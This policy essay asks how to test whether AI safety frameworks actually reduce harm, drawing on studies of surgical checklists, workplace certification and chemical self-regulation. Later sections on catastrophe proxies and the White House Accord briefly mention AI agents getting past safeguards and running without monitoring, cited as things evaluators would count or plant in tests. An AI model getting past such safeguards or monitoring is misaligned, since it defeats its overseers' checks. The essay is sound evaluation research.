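Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, tested the checklist at eight hospitals in eight countries. Staff recorded outcomes for 3,733 patients before introducing the checklist and 3,955 patients afterwards. The death rate fell from 1.5 to 0.8 per cent, and the share of patients with a major complication fell from 11.0 to 7.0 per cent.

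The researchers also checked whether practice had changed. Teams carried out all six chosen safety measures for 34 per cent of patients before the checklist and 57 per cent afterwards. At one hospital, correct use of antibiotics rose from 30 to 96 per cent and wound infections fell from 20.5 to 3.6 per cent, and the first change plausibly caused the second. At another, teams carried out all six measures for 94 per cent of patients both before and after, yet complications fell from 11.6 to 7.0 per cent. The new team briefings, which the researchers couldn't measure, might explain that fall, but so might something unrelated to the checklist.

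The study had no control group. Haynes and colleagues argue that such large improvements rarely happen by themselves within a year, and they found that having an observer in the operating room made no difference. Staff still knew their hospital was in a study, and people often work more carefully when they know someone is measuring the results. The fall in mortality is also based on only about 90 deaths. At the four hospitals in high-income countries, deaths fell from 0.9 to 0.6 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

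A much larger test came from Ontario, which began requiring hospitals in July 2010 to report publicly how often they used a surgical checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared more than 200,000 operations at 101 hospitals, in three-month periods before and after each hospital adopted a checklist. The death rate fell from 0.71 to 0.65 per cent and the complication rate from 3.86 to 3.82 per cent, but neither change was statistically significant.

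This result rules out the halving of deaths seen in the first study, but not a smaller benefit. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 20 per cent lower odds of death to 3 per cent higher. If the checklist caused the whole fall of 0.06 percentage points, it would prevent six deaths in every 10,000 operations, a large benefit for something that costs so little.

Differences in design explain part of the gap between the two studies. Trained staff looked for complications in the eight hospitals, while Urbach and colleagues relied on administrative records, which showed wound infections in only 0.6 per cent of patients. Such records may omit many complications but are unlikely to omit deaths. About 60 per cent of the Ontario operations were day surgery, where deaths are rare. But even among patients who stayed in hospital, the death rate fell only from 1.71 to 1.58 per cent.

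Implementation probably mattered more. Each of the eight hospitals had a local project leader, management support and information about its own weak points. Some had a lot of room for improvement. Ontario required no team training, although 97 of the 101 hospitals ran some kind of educational programme.

The reporting rule may also have encouraged box-ticking. Ontario's hospitals reported using the checklist in at least 98 per cent of operations after June 2010, but these figures were self-reported. At a Dutch hospital that made the checklist compulsory, teams fully completed it in only 39 per cent of operations. Patients there were much less likely to die if the team had completed it, but this is weak evidence that the checklist saved lives, because a team rushing to save a dying patient is more likely to skip it. The same problem would arise if someone compared AI teams that completed a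 safety checklist with teams that abandoned it to meet a deadline.

The Ontario data also show how easily small studies can mislead. After adopting a checklist, six hospitals had significantly fewer complications and three had significantly more. If each hospital had studied only itself, and mainly the six with fewer complications had published, the checklist would have looked effective.

In a randomised Norwegian trial, *Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes*, Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues introduced the checklist to five surgical specialties in two hospitals, one specialty at a time in random order. The complication rate fell from 19.9 per cent before the checklist to 11.5 per cent in operations where teams used all three parts of it. The fall was nearly as large, at 7.5 percentage points, when the researchers included every operation. Deaths fell from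 1.6 to 1.0 per cent, but this difference was not statistically significant.

The trial is good evidence that the checklist can reduce complications, but it randomised only five specialties, so the evidence is weaker than its 5,295 operations suggest. Orthopaedic surgery also made up 33 per cent of the operations without the checklist and 55 per cent of those with it, though the benefit remained after the researchers adjusted for this. Together, the three studies suggest that the checklist works when teams use it properly, and that a high reported compliance rate is poor evidence that they do.

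### Occupational safety certification

OHSAS 18001, the workplace safety standard, required companies to have certain procedures but didn't require a lower injury rate. ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management standard, has the same weakness, so research on OHSAS 18001 is a useful model for testing it.

Viswanathan and colleagues obtained certification records for 1995 to 2016 from some of the world's largest certifiers and linked them to the US government's injury data for individual workplaces. To avoid crediting the standard for workplaces that were already safer, they matched each certified workplace with uncertified ones that, judging by their recorded characteristics, were about equally likely to seek a certificate. They then compared how injuries changed in the two groups, a method called difference-in-differences. They estimated that certification reduced all injuries and illnesses by 20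 per cent, and cases that led to a job transfer or restricted duties by 24 per cent.

Matching can't account for things nobody recorded, such as a new factory manager who applies for a certificate and replaces the dangerous machines in the same year. The Danish study of the same standard is another reason for caution, because its certified workplaces were almost as safe two years before certification. BSI, which sells certification, nevertheless told customers that the American research had managed to "conclusively prove" the benefit. BSI said the American study covered roughly 300 certified workplaces.

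Researchers could run a similar study of ISO/IEC 42001 if certifiers shared their records and someone collected an equivalent of the injury data.

### Responsible Care

The American chemical industry created Responsible Care in the late 1980s, after a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the industry's reputation. Every member of the main trade association had to adopt six codes containing more than 100 management practices. Companies chose their own targets and graded their own progress, and the codes set no limits on pollution. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had expelled nobody for falling short.

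King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether members cleaned up faster than other companies. Since 1987, before the programme began, US law had required factories to report their emissions of toxic chemicals. The researchers followed 3,606 plants until 1996. They weighted each chemical by how dangerous it was, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then calculated

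relative emissions = actual emissions − emissions expected for a plant of that size in that branch of the industry.

Members polluted more than comparable non-members and showed no sign of improving faster. In the simpler statistical models they improved more slowly, but this difference was no longer significant once King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies. That stricter test has little power because it relies only on data from companies that joined or left during the study. Industry-wide emissions fell by nearly half, so a member could truthfully have advertised a large improvement that the programme did not cause.

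King and Lenox argue that self-regulation without penalties allows two kinds of opportunism: poor performers can join to hide behind the group's reputation, and companies can skip the work once they have joined. The evidence that the programme attracted poor performers is fairly weak. The trade association's existing members had to take part, so the early participants may simply have been those companies. Companies that joined later were no dirtier than those already in the programme. Participants may also have looked dirtier because they reported their emissions more honestly.

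Later research strengthened the finding on pollution. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, studied 3,278 plants up to 2001 and estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent compared with similar plants outside the programme.

The same two economists reached the opposite conclusion about accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?* estimates that membership cut serious accidents by 69 per cent. Member plants had more accidents than other plants, 1.59 a year per 100 plants compared with 1.12, so the estimate depends on a statistical correction for which companies joined. The correction implies that member plants would have had 4.31 accidents per 100 without the programme, nearly four times the rate at other plants. Members did run more hazardous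 plants, but a gap that large is a lot to infer from a model, and the result was significant only at the 10 per cent level.

If both findings are right, money may explain the difference. Preventing accidents lowers a company's insurance and liability costs, and managers can prevent many of them just by being attentive. Cutting pollution often means buying new equipment, and many of the chemicals were unregulated, so a company gained little by cutting them. A voluntary AI framework might similarly work best on failures that cost the developer money, such as a chatbot that gives customers wrong prices, and worst on harm to people who aren't customers.

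The research also seems to have changed the programme. An industry representative responded to King and Lenox's findings in the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), saying that the association had replaced its old codes and added a security programme with outside verification. The association approved outside certification for the whole programme in 2002 and required it from 2005. In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King cites a government report that credits the research with directly helping to improve Responsible Care.

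In *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2014) tested the improvement by comparing 1,460 plants before and after 2005. They found that outside certification had no significant effect on accidents. They also found that the programme itself had no significant effect on accidents between 1995 and 2010, so any earlier benefit had either faded or spread to the rest of the industry. They cite Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) as evidence that members cut pollution more than other plants did after certification began. Outside checks may therefore have helped most where companies had the least reason of their own to improve.

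King and Lenox contrast the chemical industry with American nuclear power, where a detailed study by Joseph Rees judged self-regulation highly successful. The nuclear industry's own safety body had few members and the backing of a government regulator. Twice it passed its private assessment of a plant to the regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown. Frontier AI resembles nuclear power more than chemicals in having so few companies. But the chemical and nuclear industries differ in too many ways for the comparison to prove that penalties explain the nuclear industry's success.

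### Safety cases

Frontier AI developers borrowed the safety case from older safety-critical industries. According to the Health Foundation's *Using safety cases in industry and healthcare*, a review of six such industries, a safety case typically includes the company's plan for monitoring whether its risk controls work. Although these industries have long used safety cases, there has been little research on whether safety cases reduce accidents.

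Defenders argue that a safety case makes a company think about its own risks, which a standard list of rules can't do. In the Health Foundation's *A proactive approach to safety management*, Mark-Alexander Sujan, who led the foundation's research, says hospital inspectors might move from checking compliance to judging how well a hospital manages risk. A written argument also gives outsiders something definite to criticise.

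Critics worry that people who have to argue that a system is safe will look mainly for evidence that it is. Supporters of safety cases accept that this happens. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) lists confirmation bias among the weaknesses of current practice, along with cases that engineers write after the design is finished and cases that amount to a paperwork exercise. It proposes a process in which the writers look for ways the system might be unsafe.

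*Debunking safety cases*, a defence of safety cases by the safety consultancy Risktec, concedes failures in the British military that an inquiry into the loss of a Nimrod aircraft exposed. It answers critics by describing what a good safety case looks like. This is useful advice but a poor defence, because if defenders attribute every failure to a bad safety case, no accident can count against the method. To test it, they would have to say in advance which safety cases are good and then compare the accident records.

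THIS Institute's *What can safety cases offer for patient safety?* describes an evaluation of a programme at nine British hospitals between 2011 and 2016. The programme was the first documented attempt to apply safety cases to the steps of a patient's care. The Health Foundation, which paid for it, called the early evidence encouraging while hospitals were still preparing their cases. Its example was a team in Bath that aimed to give people with Parkinson's disease their medication on time. A hospital could easily measure this by comparing the share of late doses on wards with and without a safety case.

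Testing is harder in the industries where safety cases began. If the law requires a safety case for every offshore platform, researchers have no platforms without one for comparison, and major accidents are too rare for accident rates to show whether safety cases work. Researchers could still run a seeded-fault test, in which reviewers look for deliberately planted faults. Half the reviewers would get a safety case and the other half only the underlying test reports. AI developers could take part in such an experiment now.

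### What made testing possible

The studies of the checklist, the workplace standard and Responsible Care benefited from outcome data, many similar sites and frameworks that changed little during the research. AI deployment meets these conditions only in some places.

| Where the AI framework applies | Outcome data | Similar sites | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals that use diagnostic AI | good, since hospitals already record deaths and later diagnoses | many | software changes, but oversight rules can stay fixed |
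| Lenders and employers | decisions on file, but mostly private | many | fairly good |
| Chatbot companies | company logs and press reports | few large ones | poor, because models change within months |
| Frontier developers, for catastrophic risk | no catastrophes to count | about a dozen | poor, because developers rewrite their policies |

The best outcome data came from people with no stake in the framework. Before Responsible Care existed, the government had already started collecting emissions reports from every large chemical plant, so plants whose owners joined could be compared with those whose owners didn't. Public records of AI incidents depend heavily on the press and can't support such a comparison. But researchers can sometimes collect their own data. Haynes and colleagues put one full-time data collector in each hospital, and a study of AI in lending could do the same at each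 bank.

The number of similar sites depends on whose behaviour the framework is meant to change. Only a few companies build frontier models, but thousands of hospitals, banks and employers use AI products. Frameworks for those users are therefore much easier to test than frameworks for developers, and a result from one group may not apply to the other. For example, a hospital checklist for reviewing AI diagnoses could pass a large trial, but that result wouldn't show whether a developer's capability thresholds work.

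Stability matters less when the harm is common and appears quickly. Most of the eight hospitals needed less than three months for each half of the checklist study, and an AI product might well go that long without a major change. The hospitals also adjusted the checklist to their own routines, so a framework doesn't have to be identical everywhere to be tested. But Responsible Care's effect on pollution took years to measure, and few AI frameworks or models stay the same for that long.

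The studies also needed some organisations to go without the framework, at least for a while. Research on Responsible Care compared members with non-members, and the Norwegian research compared organisations that started using the framework at different times. If a law imposed an AI framework on every company on the same day, there would be no such comparison group. Starting with a randomly chosen half would create a trial at little extra cost.

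Researchers also need to know who adopted the framework and when. To find out, Urbach and colleagues had to contact all 133 surgical hospitals in Ontario, and 130 answered. AI companies may be less forthcoming, so a regulator that wants a framework tested should record adoption dates from the start.

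## What standard of evidence a framework should meet

How much evidence a framework needs depends on what its supporters claim for it and whether anyone has to use it. A voluntary checklist meant to start a discussion needs little. A law that makes companies follow a framework on the grounds that it reduces harm should rest on a comparison with companies that don't follow it, or at least include a plan for one. Nobody can count outcomes for catastrophic risks, but evaluators can test the steps that are supposed to prevent them. The current rules for frontier developers in California's frontier AI law, the EU's code of practice and the White House Accord call for published policies, risk assessments or audits, but none requires proof that these reduce harm.

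### Four positions

Some people think a government should not impose a framework until someone has shown that it works. Compulsory frameworks use money and staff time, and politicians rarely repeal them. A framework that fails can also do damage by making people feel safer than they are, a risk Kuehnert and colleagues warn about with untested tools.

Politicians and investors have made a similar demand of AI laws, but they usually ask for evidence of the danger, not of the remedy. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes two examples. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed an AI safety bill in 2024 and said that regulation must rest on "empirical evidence and science". The investor Martin Casado wants regulators to understand how much risk AI adds to existing computer systems before they write new rules. The two kinds of evidence are easy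 to confuse, but a city could have excellent evidence that hiring software discriminates and none that audits reduce the discrimination.

The main objection to requiring proof first is that it rewards companies for not producing any. Casper and colleagues compare the requirement to the tobacco industry's calls for more research. A former head of research at British American Tobacco later called the demand for scientific proof "a formula for inaction and delay".

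Some evidence suggests that companies won't volunteer the proof, so regulators who rely on them for it may wait a long time. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, analysed 2,664 public comments on 40 US government proposals and requests for information about AI. Among comments of similar length, those from businesses cited less evidence, while those from universities, civil society and government bodies cited more research and legal sources. The study counted citations, so it could miss a company's account of its own experience, and it doesn't show that companies were hiding anything.

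A more flexible view is that the evidence required should depend on the claim and the harm a mistake would cause. Berman and colleagues point out that saying a tool is easy to use is a narrower claim than saying it solves an ethical problem, and matters less if it is wrong. On this view, a rule meant to reduce discrimination needs evidence about its effect on discrimination.

Requiring more evidence when the stakes are higher works well for ordinary products. But under this rule, frameworks meant to prevent catastrophe would need the most evidence, and they have no outcome data. High stakes also make it dangerous to do nothing, so we can't decide how much evidence to require from the stakes alone.

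People who favour acting early start from that cost. Suppose a framework has a probability *p* of working, prevents harm worth *B* a year if it works, and costs *C* a year. Its expected benefit while researchers are still testing it is

*p* × *B* − *C*.

If *B* is 100, *C* is 5 and *p* is only 10 per cent, the expected net benefit is 5, so adopting the framework makes sense even though it will probably be useless. A good safety record is no reason to wait either. Casper and colleagues mention the space shuttle *Challenger*, which flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986.

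The value of *p* is a guess, and a large enough *B* can justify almost anything. Opposite measures can both sound plausible. Publishing a model's weights might let outsiders find its faults, and keeping them secret might stop criminals from removing its safeguards. The formula justifies both if the catastrophe is bad enough, but a developer can't do both.

Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with AI, from process rules, which govern how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule and a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. Casper and colleagues accept that weak evidence can be a fair reason to postpone a substantive rule, but they think it is a reason to pass process rules, because these produce the missing evidence. Their proposal is therefore narrower than the general defense of early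 action it is sometimes taken for.

That amounts to a fourth position, that governments should act now, but mainly in ways that help them learn. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) similarly argues that carefully designed policy can speed up the science that later policy needs. Casper and colleagues list 15 goals for such policy, including registers of powerful models, outside risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. By their count, the European Union had fully adopted nine of them by February 2025, and the United States had fully adopted one.

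Casper and colleagues also argue that the drawbacks are minor. If a government required developers to register any model above a certain size, some companies would do unnecessary paperwork, a risk that Casper and colleagues call "practically negligible".

Process rules can fail in ways that Casper and colleagues underestimate. They expect written records to improve companies' behaviour because courts and the public can examine them. New York City's hiring law is a process rule, and it has produced so little usable data that nobody can calculate a compliance rate. The prospect of a lawsuit gave employers there a reason to keep bad audits private. Better enforcement might have prevented this, but that claim also needs testing.

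None of the 15 goals explicitly includes testing whether a required practice works. A government could adopt them all, collect thousands of documents and still have no comparison group. The position is the most sensible of the four, but only if the government decides in advance what it wants to learn and how the rule will help it learn that.

### How education grades evidence

The What Works Clearinghouse (2022), the US government's reviewer of education research, gives a study two separate ratings. The research rating reflects how well the study supports a causal claim, and the effectiveness rating reflects what it found. A strong study of an ineffective reading programme would get a high research rating and a low effectiveness rating.

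The design of a study limits its research rating. AI research already has examples of most of these designs.

| How the study forms its comparison | Highest research rating | Closest AI example |
|---|---|---|
| random assignment | meets standards without reservations | Boyd's experiment with datasheets |
| a cut-off, such as a test score | meets standards without reservations | none yet, but a law that applies above a certain company size could provide one |
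| similar groups without random assignment | meets standards with reservations | the test of new model cards on Hugging Face |
| none, only before and after | not eligible for review as a group study | most pilots |

A randomised study loses its top rating if too many participants drop out. A study fails completely if one of its groups contains only one school, because anything peculiar to that school could explain the result. By the same rule, a study would fail if it compared one AI company that has a framework to several that don't.

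The outcome measure also has to be fair to both groups. The Clearinghouse rejects measures that are "overaligned" with the programme, such as a vocabulary test made up of words that only one group has studied. Evaluators of AI frameworks could easily make this mistake. If they judged a safety checklist by how many of its items each team completed, the teams with the checklist would score higher even if their products were no safer.

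Strong evidence requires a positive, statistically significant combined result, with most of its weight coming from studies with the top research rating. The studies must cover more than one site and at least 350 people, and any harmful effects must not outweigh the benefit. Moderate evidence can come from weaker designs, and promising evidence can come from a small sample or a single site. Boyd's experiment had 23 participants and no significant result, so the Clearinghouse would probably call the effect uncertain.

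Strict grading can exclude useful early evidence. The eight-hospital study of the surgical checklist would probably not qualify because it had no control group, although a later randomised trial supported its finding on complications. Excluding such evidence seems acceptable when a government is deciding whether to impose something on everyone, but not when a single hospital is deciding whether to try a cheap checklist.

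The Clearinghouse's guides for teachers can also include untested advice that merely "demonstrates a rationale", meaning that it rests on theory and expert opinion. US education law has a similar tier, but it also requires that a study of the effects be under way or about to start, according to REL Midwest's *Aligning Evidence-based Clearinghouses with ESSA*. This would be a good minimum for a compulsory AI framework, because it lets a government act on a plausible idea without leaving it untested indefinitely.

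Berman and colleagues would borrow the Clearinghouse's practices more than its grades. They want evaluators to describe their participants and setting in enough detail for a company to judge whether its situation is similar. They also want shared standards that someone keeps up to date, more replication, and preregistration, in which researchers publish their hypothesis before they run the study. They suggest that the field could maintain common study designs and a pool of willing participants so that each research team doesn't have to find its own.

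They also warn against copying education too closely. Critics say that schools judged by a single measure of learning may teach pupils to take tests. Similarly, an AI clearinghouse that graded every framework on differences in error rates could favour frameworks that improve that number but neglect privacy or safety.

A clearinghouse also needs secure funding. Education Week's *Educators Reeling as Trump Takes ‘Sledgehammer’ to Education Department Contracts* (2025) reported, citing people familiar with the programmes, that the Clearinghouse's contract was among those the government cancelled that February. Governing, a magazine about state and local government, later reported that the department was partly reinstating a contract to run it. An AI equivalent that depended on one government's budget could disappear in the same way, and one that depended on AI companies would have a conflict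 of interest.

### Substitutes for counting catastrophes

A framework can prevent a catastrophe only if staff recognise a dangerous model, managers act on the warning, and the safeguards then work. Suppose staff recognise 90 per cent of dangerous models, managers act on 80 per cent of the warnings, and the safeguards stop 70 per cent of attacks. The framework then prevents about half of the attacks (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.504). An evaluator has to test all three steps, because each rate looks adequate alone.

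Seeded-fault tests can measure how reliably testers recognise models with planted faults, and the rule of three gives the number of models needed. If testers catch all of 20 such models, their true miss rate could still be as high as about 14 per cent. To show with 95 per cent confidence that it is below 5 per cent, they would have to catch about 60 in a row. The models should also differ from one another, because 60 slight variations on one model may all have the same weakness.

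Near misses, such as when an AI agent gets past one safeguard before another stops it, can show how often safeguards fail in real use. A company that looks harder will find more of them, but a method biologists use to count fish can help correct for that. Suppose one team finds 30 near misses in a company's logs and a second team, working separately, finds 20, including 12 that the first team also found. The second team has then found 40 per cent of the first team's list. If it found the same share of all near misses, there were 20 ÷ 0.4, or 50, 12 of which neither team found. The estimate will be too low if some kinds of near miss are hard for everyone to find.

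Developers can also record predictions and let outsiders check them. For example, a developer might predict that each of 20 safeguards has a 5 per cent chance of failing during three months of attacks by outside testers, which means about one should fail. If the predictions were accurate and the failures independent, the chance of four or more failures would be less than 2 per cent, so four failures would be good evidence of overconfidence. Decisions under a frontier framework depend on the developer's own estimates of risk, and if its predictions about small failures are badly wrong, its estimates of catastrophic risk are hard to trust. Accurate predictions about small failures wouldn't prove those estimates right, however.

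In independent replication, a second team repeats a dangerous-capability test without knowing the first team's score, to check whether the result depends on who ran the test. If a model succeeds at 40 per cent of the tasks for one team and 65 per cent for the other, a threshold of 50 per cent is not yet a usable rule. The teams should compare their reasoning as well as their verdicts, because they can reach the same verdict for different reasons, as METR and Anthropic did on Anthropic's models.

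These methods all work best on dangers that someone has already imagined, and they can't establish that a framework makes catastrophe less likely overall. They can still show that a framework doesn't work, which is more than anyone can learn from a few years without a disaster.

### What current rules require

California has gone furthest in making frontier frameworks compulsory. *SB 53*, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires large frontier developers to write, implement and publish a framework. According to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill, they must also publish reports on their models and tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about critical safety incidents. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* describes it as the first state law specifically about frontier AI safety and transparency.

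The law requires developers to publish a framework and follow it. Companies have a reason to promise less, because a developer could satisfy the law by following a weak framework but violate it by breaking a promise in a strong one. But the law also makes promises easier to check, and incident reports could eventually help evaluators if developers define incidents consistently.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its chapter on safety and security covers the most capable models. Developers that sign it agree to adopt a framework, assess and reduce serious risks, and report on their models to the EU's AI Office. They must also review whether they have followed the framework and whether it is adequate. The review of adequacy comes closer to testing whether the framework works,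 but developers can rely on judgement, without comparing what happened with what would have happened without the framework. The code also sets scientific standards for model tests, but these improve evidence about the model more than evidence about the framework.

President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed the White House Accord in September 2026. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) relays a description of the accord as nonbinding. The companies have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, according to a Reuters report published in The Jerusalem Post as *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*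 (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies also have a January deadline for board reviews.

A company could meet all of these deadlines without making its models safer. The value of an audit depends on what the auditor may see, which standards the auditor applies and whether anyone can read the result. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that the accord's provisions for independent assessment contain a giant loophole and asks who will audit the auditors. Desai's firm sells accredited AI assurance, so it has a financial interest in the answer, but the question is a good one. The government could partly answer it with seeded-fault tests. Before relying on an auditor, it could supply company records with planted lapses, such as an AI agent running without monitoring, and count how many the auditor finds.

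The January standards could also require each company to record its launch plans before dangerous-capability tests, so that an auditor can see whether the results ever change the plans. This would take almost no extra work and would provide the first such evidence about several companies at once.

### Two worked cases

The four positions lead to different advice about two proposed rules. One is a city's bias-audit rule, which would make employers that score job applicants with software pay for a yearly independent audit and publish the results. The other is a government's capability threshold for frontier developers, which would require strong safeguards on any model that gives novices substantial help with biological weapons. The table sets out a fair test of each rule.

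| | Bias-audit rule | Capability threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | the rule reduces discrimination in hiring | dangerous models get effective safeguards before release |
| Outcome | the gap in interview invitations between matched applicants | dangerous models recognised, launch plans changed, and help that novices still get |
| Comparison | employers that start two years later, chosen at random | harmless models, the plans recorded before testing, and the same model without safeguards |
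| Evaluator | a university team that sells no audits | a public body that can publish without the developer's consent |
| Failure | the results rule out a halving of the gap | testers clear a planted dangerous model, high scores never change a launch, or the trial can't rule out that safeguarded models raise novices' success by 5 percentage points |

### Hiring audits

The city should not use the published audits to measure success, because employers could improve their scores without treating applicants better, or stop using the software and publish nothing. Evaluators could instead send employers pairs of fictitious applications that are equally good but suggest applicants of different races or sexes. This also measures discrimination by human recruiters, so it would show whether employers that stopped using the software became fairer.

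Suppose employers invite 24 per cent of one group to interview and 20 per cent of the other. The evaluators would need roughly 54,000 applications and several hundred employers to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in that gap from four percentage points to two. They would need more applications if employers differ a lot. Although this is a large study, it is small compared with the number of people the rule would affect.

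The evaluators should choose the employers before anyone knows which will start first. If employers could leave the study by saying the rule didn't cover them, those that remained would probably be unusually careful. For the same reason, an employer that drops its software should stay in the study.

The trial satisfies most of what both sides want. It tests the rule before the city imposes it on everyone, as those who want proof first would ask. Those who want to act early would object that half of the applicants must wait two years for protection, and that objection would be strong if the rule clearly worked or if the city could enforce it everywhere at once. But a city with few inspectors and a shortage of competent auditors would have to start with some employers anyway. Choosing them at random has little downside and lets the city learn whether the rule works.

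If the city claimed only that the rule would inform applicants, a simpler test would be enough. Researchers could ask applicants what they had learned from an audit and whether it affected where they applied.

Audits would cost small employers disproportionately more per hire. If an audit costs $20,000, an employer that hires 2,000 people a year pays $10 per hire, while one that hires five pays $4,000. The small employer's audit would also be nearly meaningless. If it interviews two of ten male applicants and one of ten female applicants, women's selection rate is half of men's, but a single decision accounts for the difference.

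It would make more sense for the software's seller to pay for a large audit covering many small customers, and for the city to check a sample of them. The city could also exempt small employers. That would leave their applicants without protection, but researchers could compare employers just above and just below the size limit.

### A capability threshold

If the government had to prove that the threshold reduces biological attacks before imposing it, it could never impose it, because the trial would need dozens of attacks. Anyone who demands proof first would have to accept tests of the separate steps or admit that their standard rules out any policy against rare catastrophes. Requiring evidence that matches the claim leads to the same tests, because the threshold's supporters claim only that dangerous models will get effective safeguards in time.

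The evaluators would plant about 60 models with a concealed ability among a larger number of harmless ones. The ability could be a safe stand-in for the real danger, such as a difficult but harmless laboratory procedure. Failing the threshold because of a single miss is strict, since even testers who miss only 1 per cent of dangerous models would have a 45 per cent chance of missing at least one in 60. The government should treat a failure as a reason to improve the tests and repeat them with new models, not as proof that thresholds are useless. Testers should also report how many harmless models they flagged, because a threshold that stops everything will soon lose support.

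Testing the safeguards takes a human uplift trial. Suppose 10 per cent of participants succeed with ordinary tools, 30 per cent with an unprotected model and 12 per cent with a protected one. About 150 people, divided between the two versions of the model, would usually be enough to show that the safeguards help. Showing that little danger remains takes a larger trial. Even if the protected model gave no help at all, a trial would need about 1,100 people to have an 80 per cent chance of ruling out an uplift of 5 percentage points over ordinary tools. A developer that announces a successful small trial may therefore have shown only that its safeguards reduce the danger.

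The case for acting before the results arrive is much stronger for biological risks than for hiring. A city can correct an ineffective audit rule after two years, but it may be impossible to undo the release of a dangerous model, especially if anyone can download it. An unnecessary safeguard mostly costs money and inconveniences legitimate biologists. The government could reasonably impose the threshold immediately if the tests start at the same time and it publishes a date for revising or withdrawing the rule.

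Small developers pose a harder problem here than small employers do. Casper and colleagues answer the complaint that process rules are too burdensome by pointing out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have already promised to do much of the same work. That doesn't help a company of 20 people that adapts someone else's model. Berman and colleagues note that smaller companies may not be able to employ anyone to work only on responsible AI, and such a company couldn't build 60 planted models or recruit 1,100 participants.

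California avoids the problem by requiring frameworks only from large frontier developers. That is reasonable while only large companies can build the most dangerous models. As those models' abilities become cheaper, a size limit will protect the public less, because a small company's model with the same abilities could be just as dangerous. A public testing body could instead keep a secret set of planted models, validate the test once, and run it free for small developers, who would still have to pay for any safeguards their models needed.
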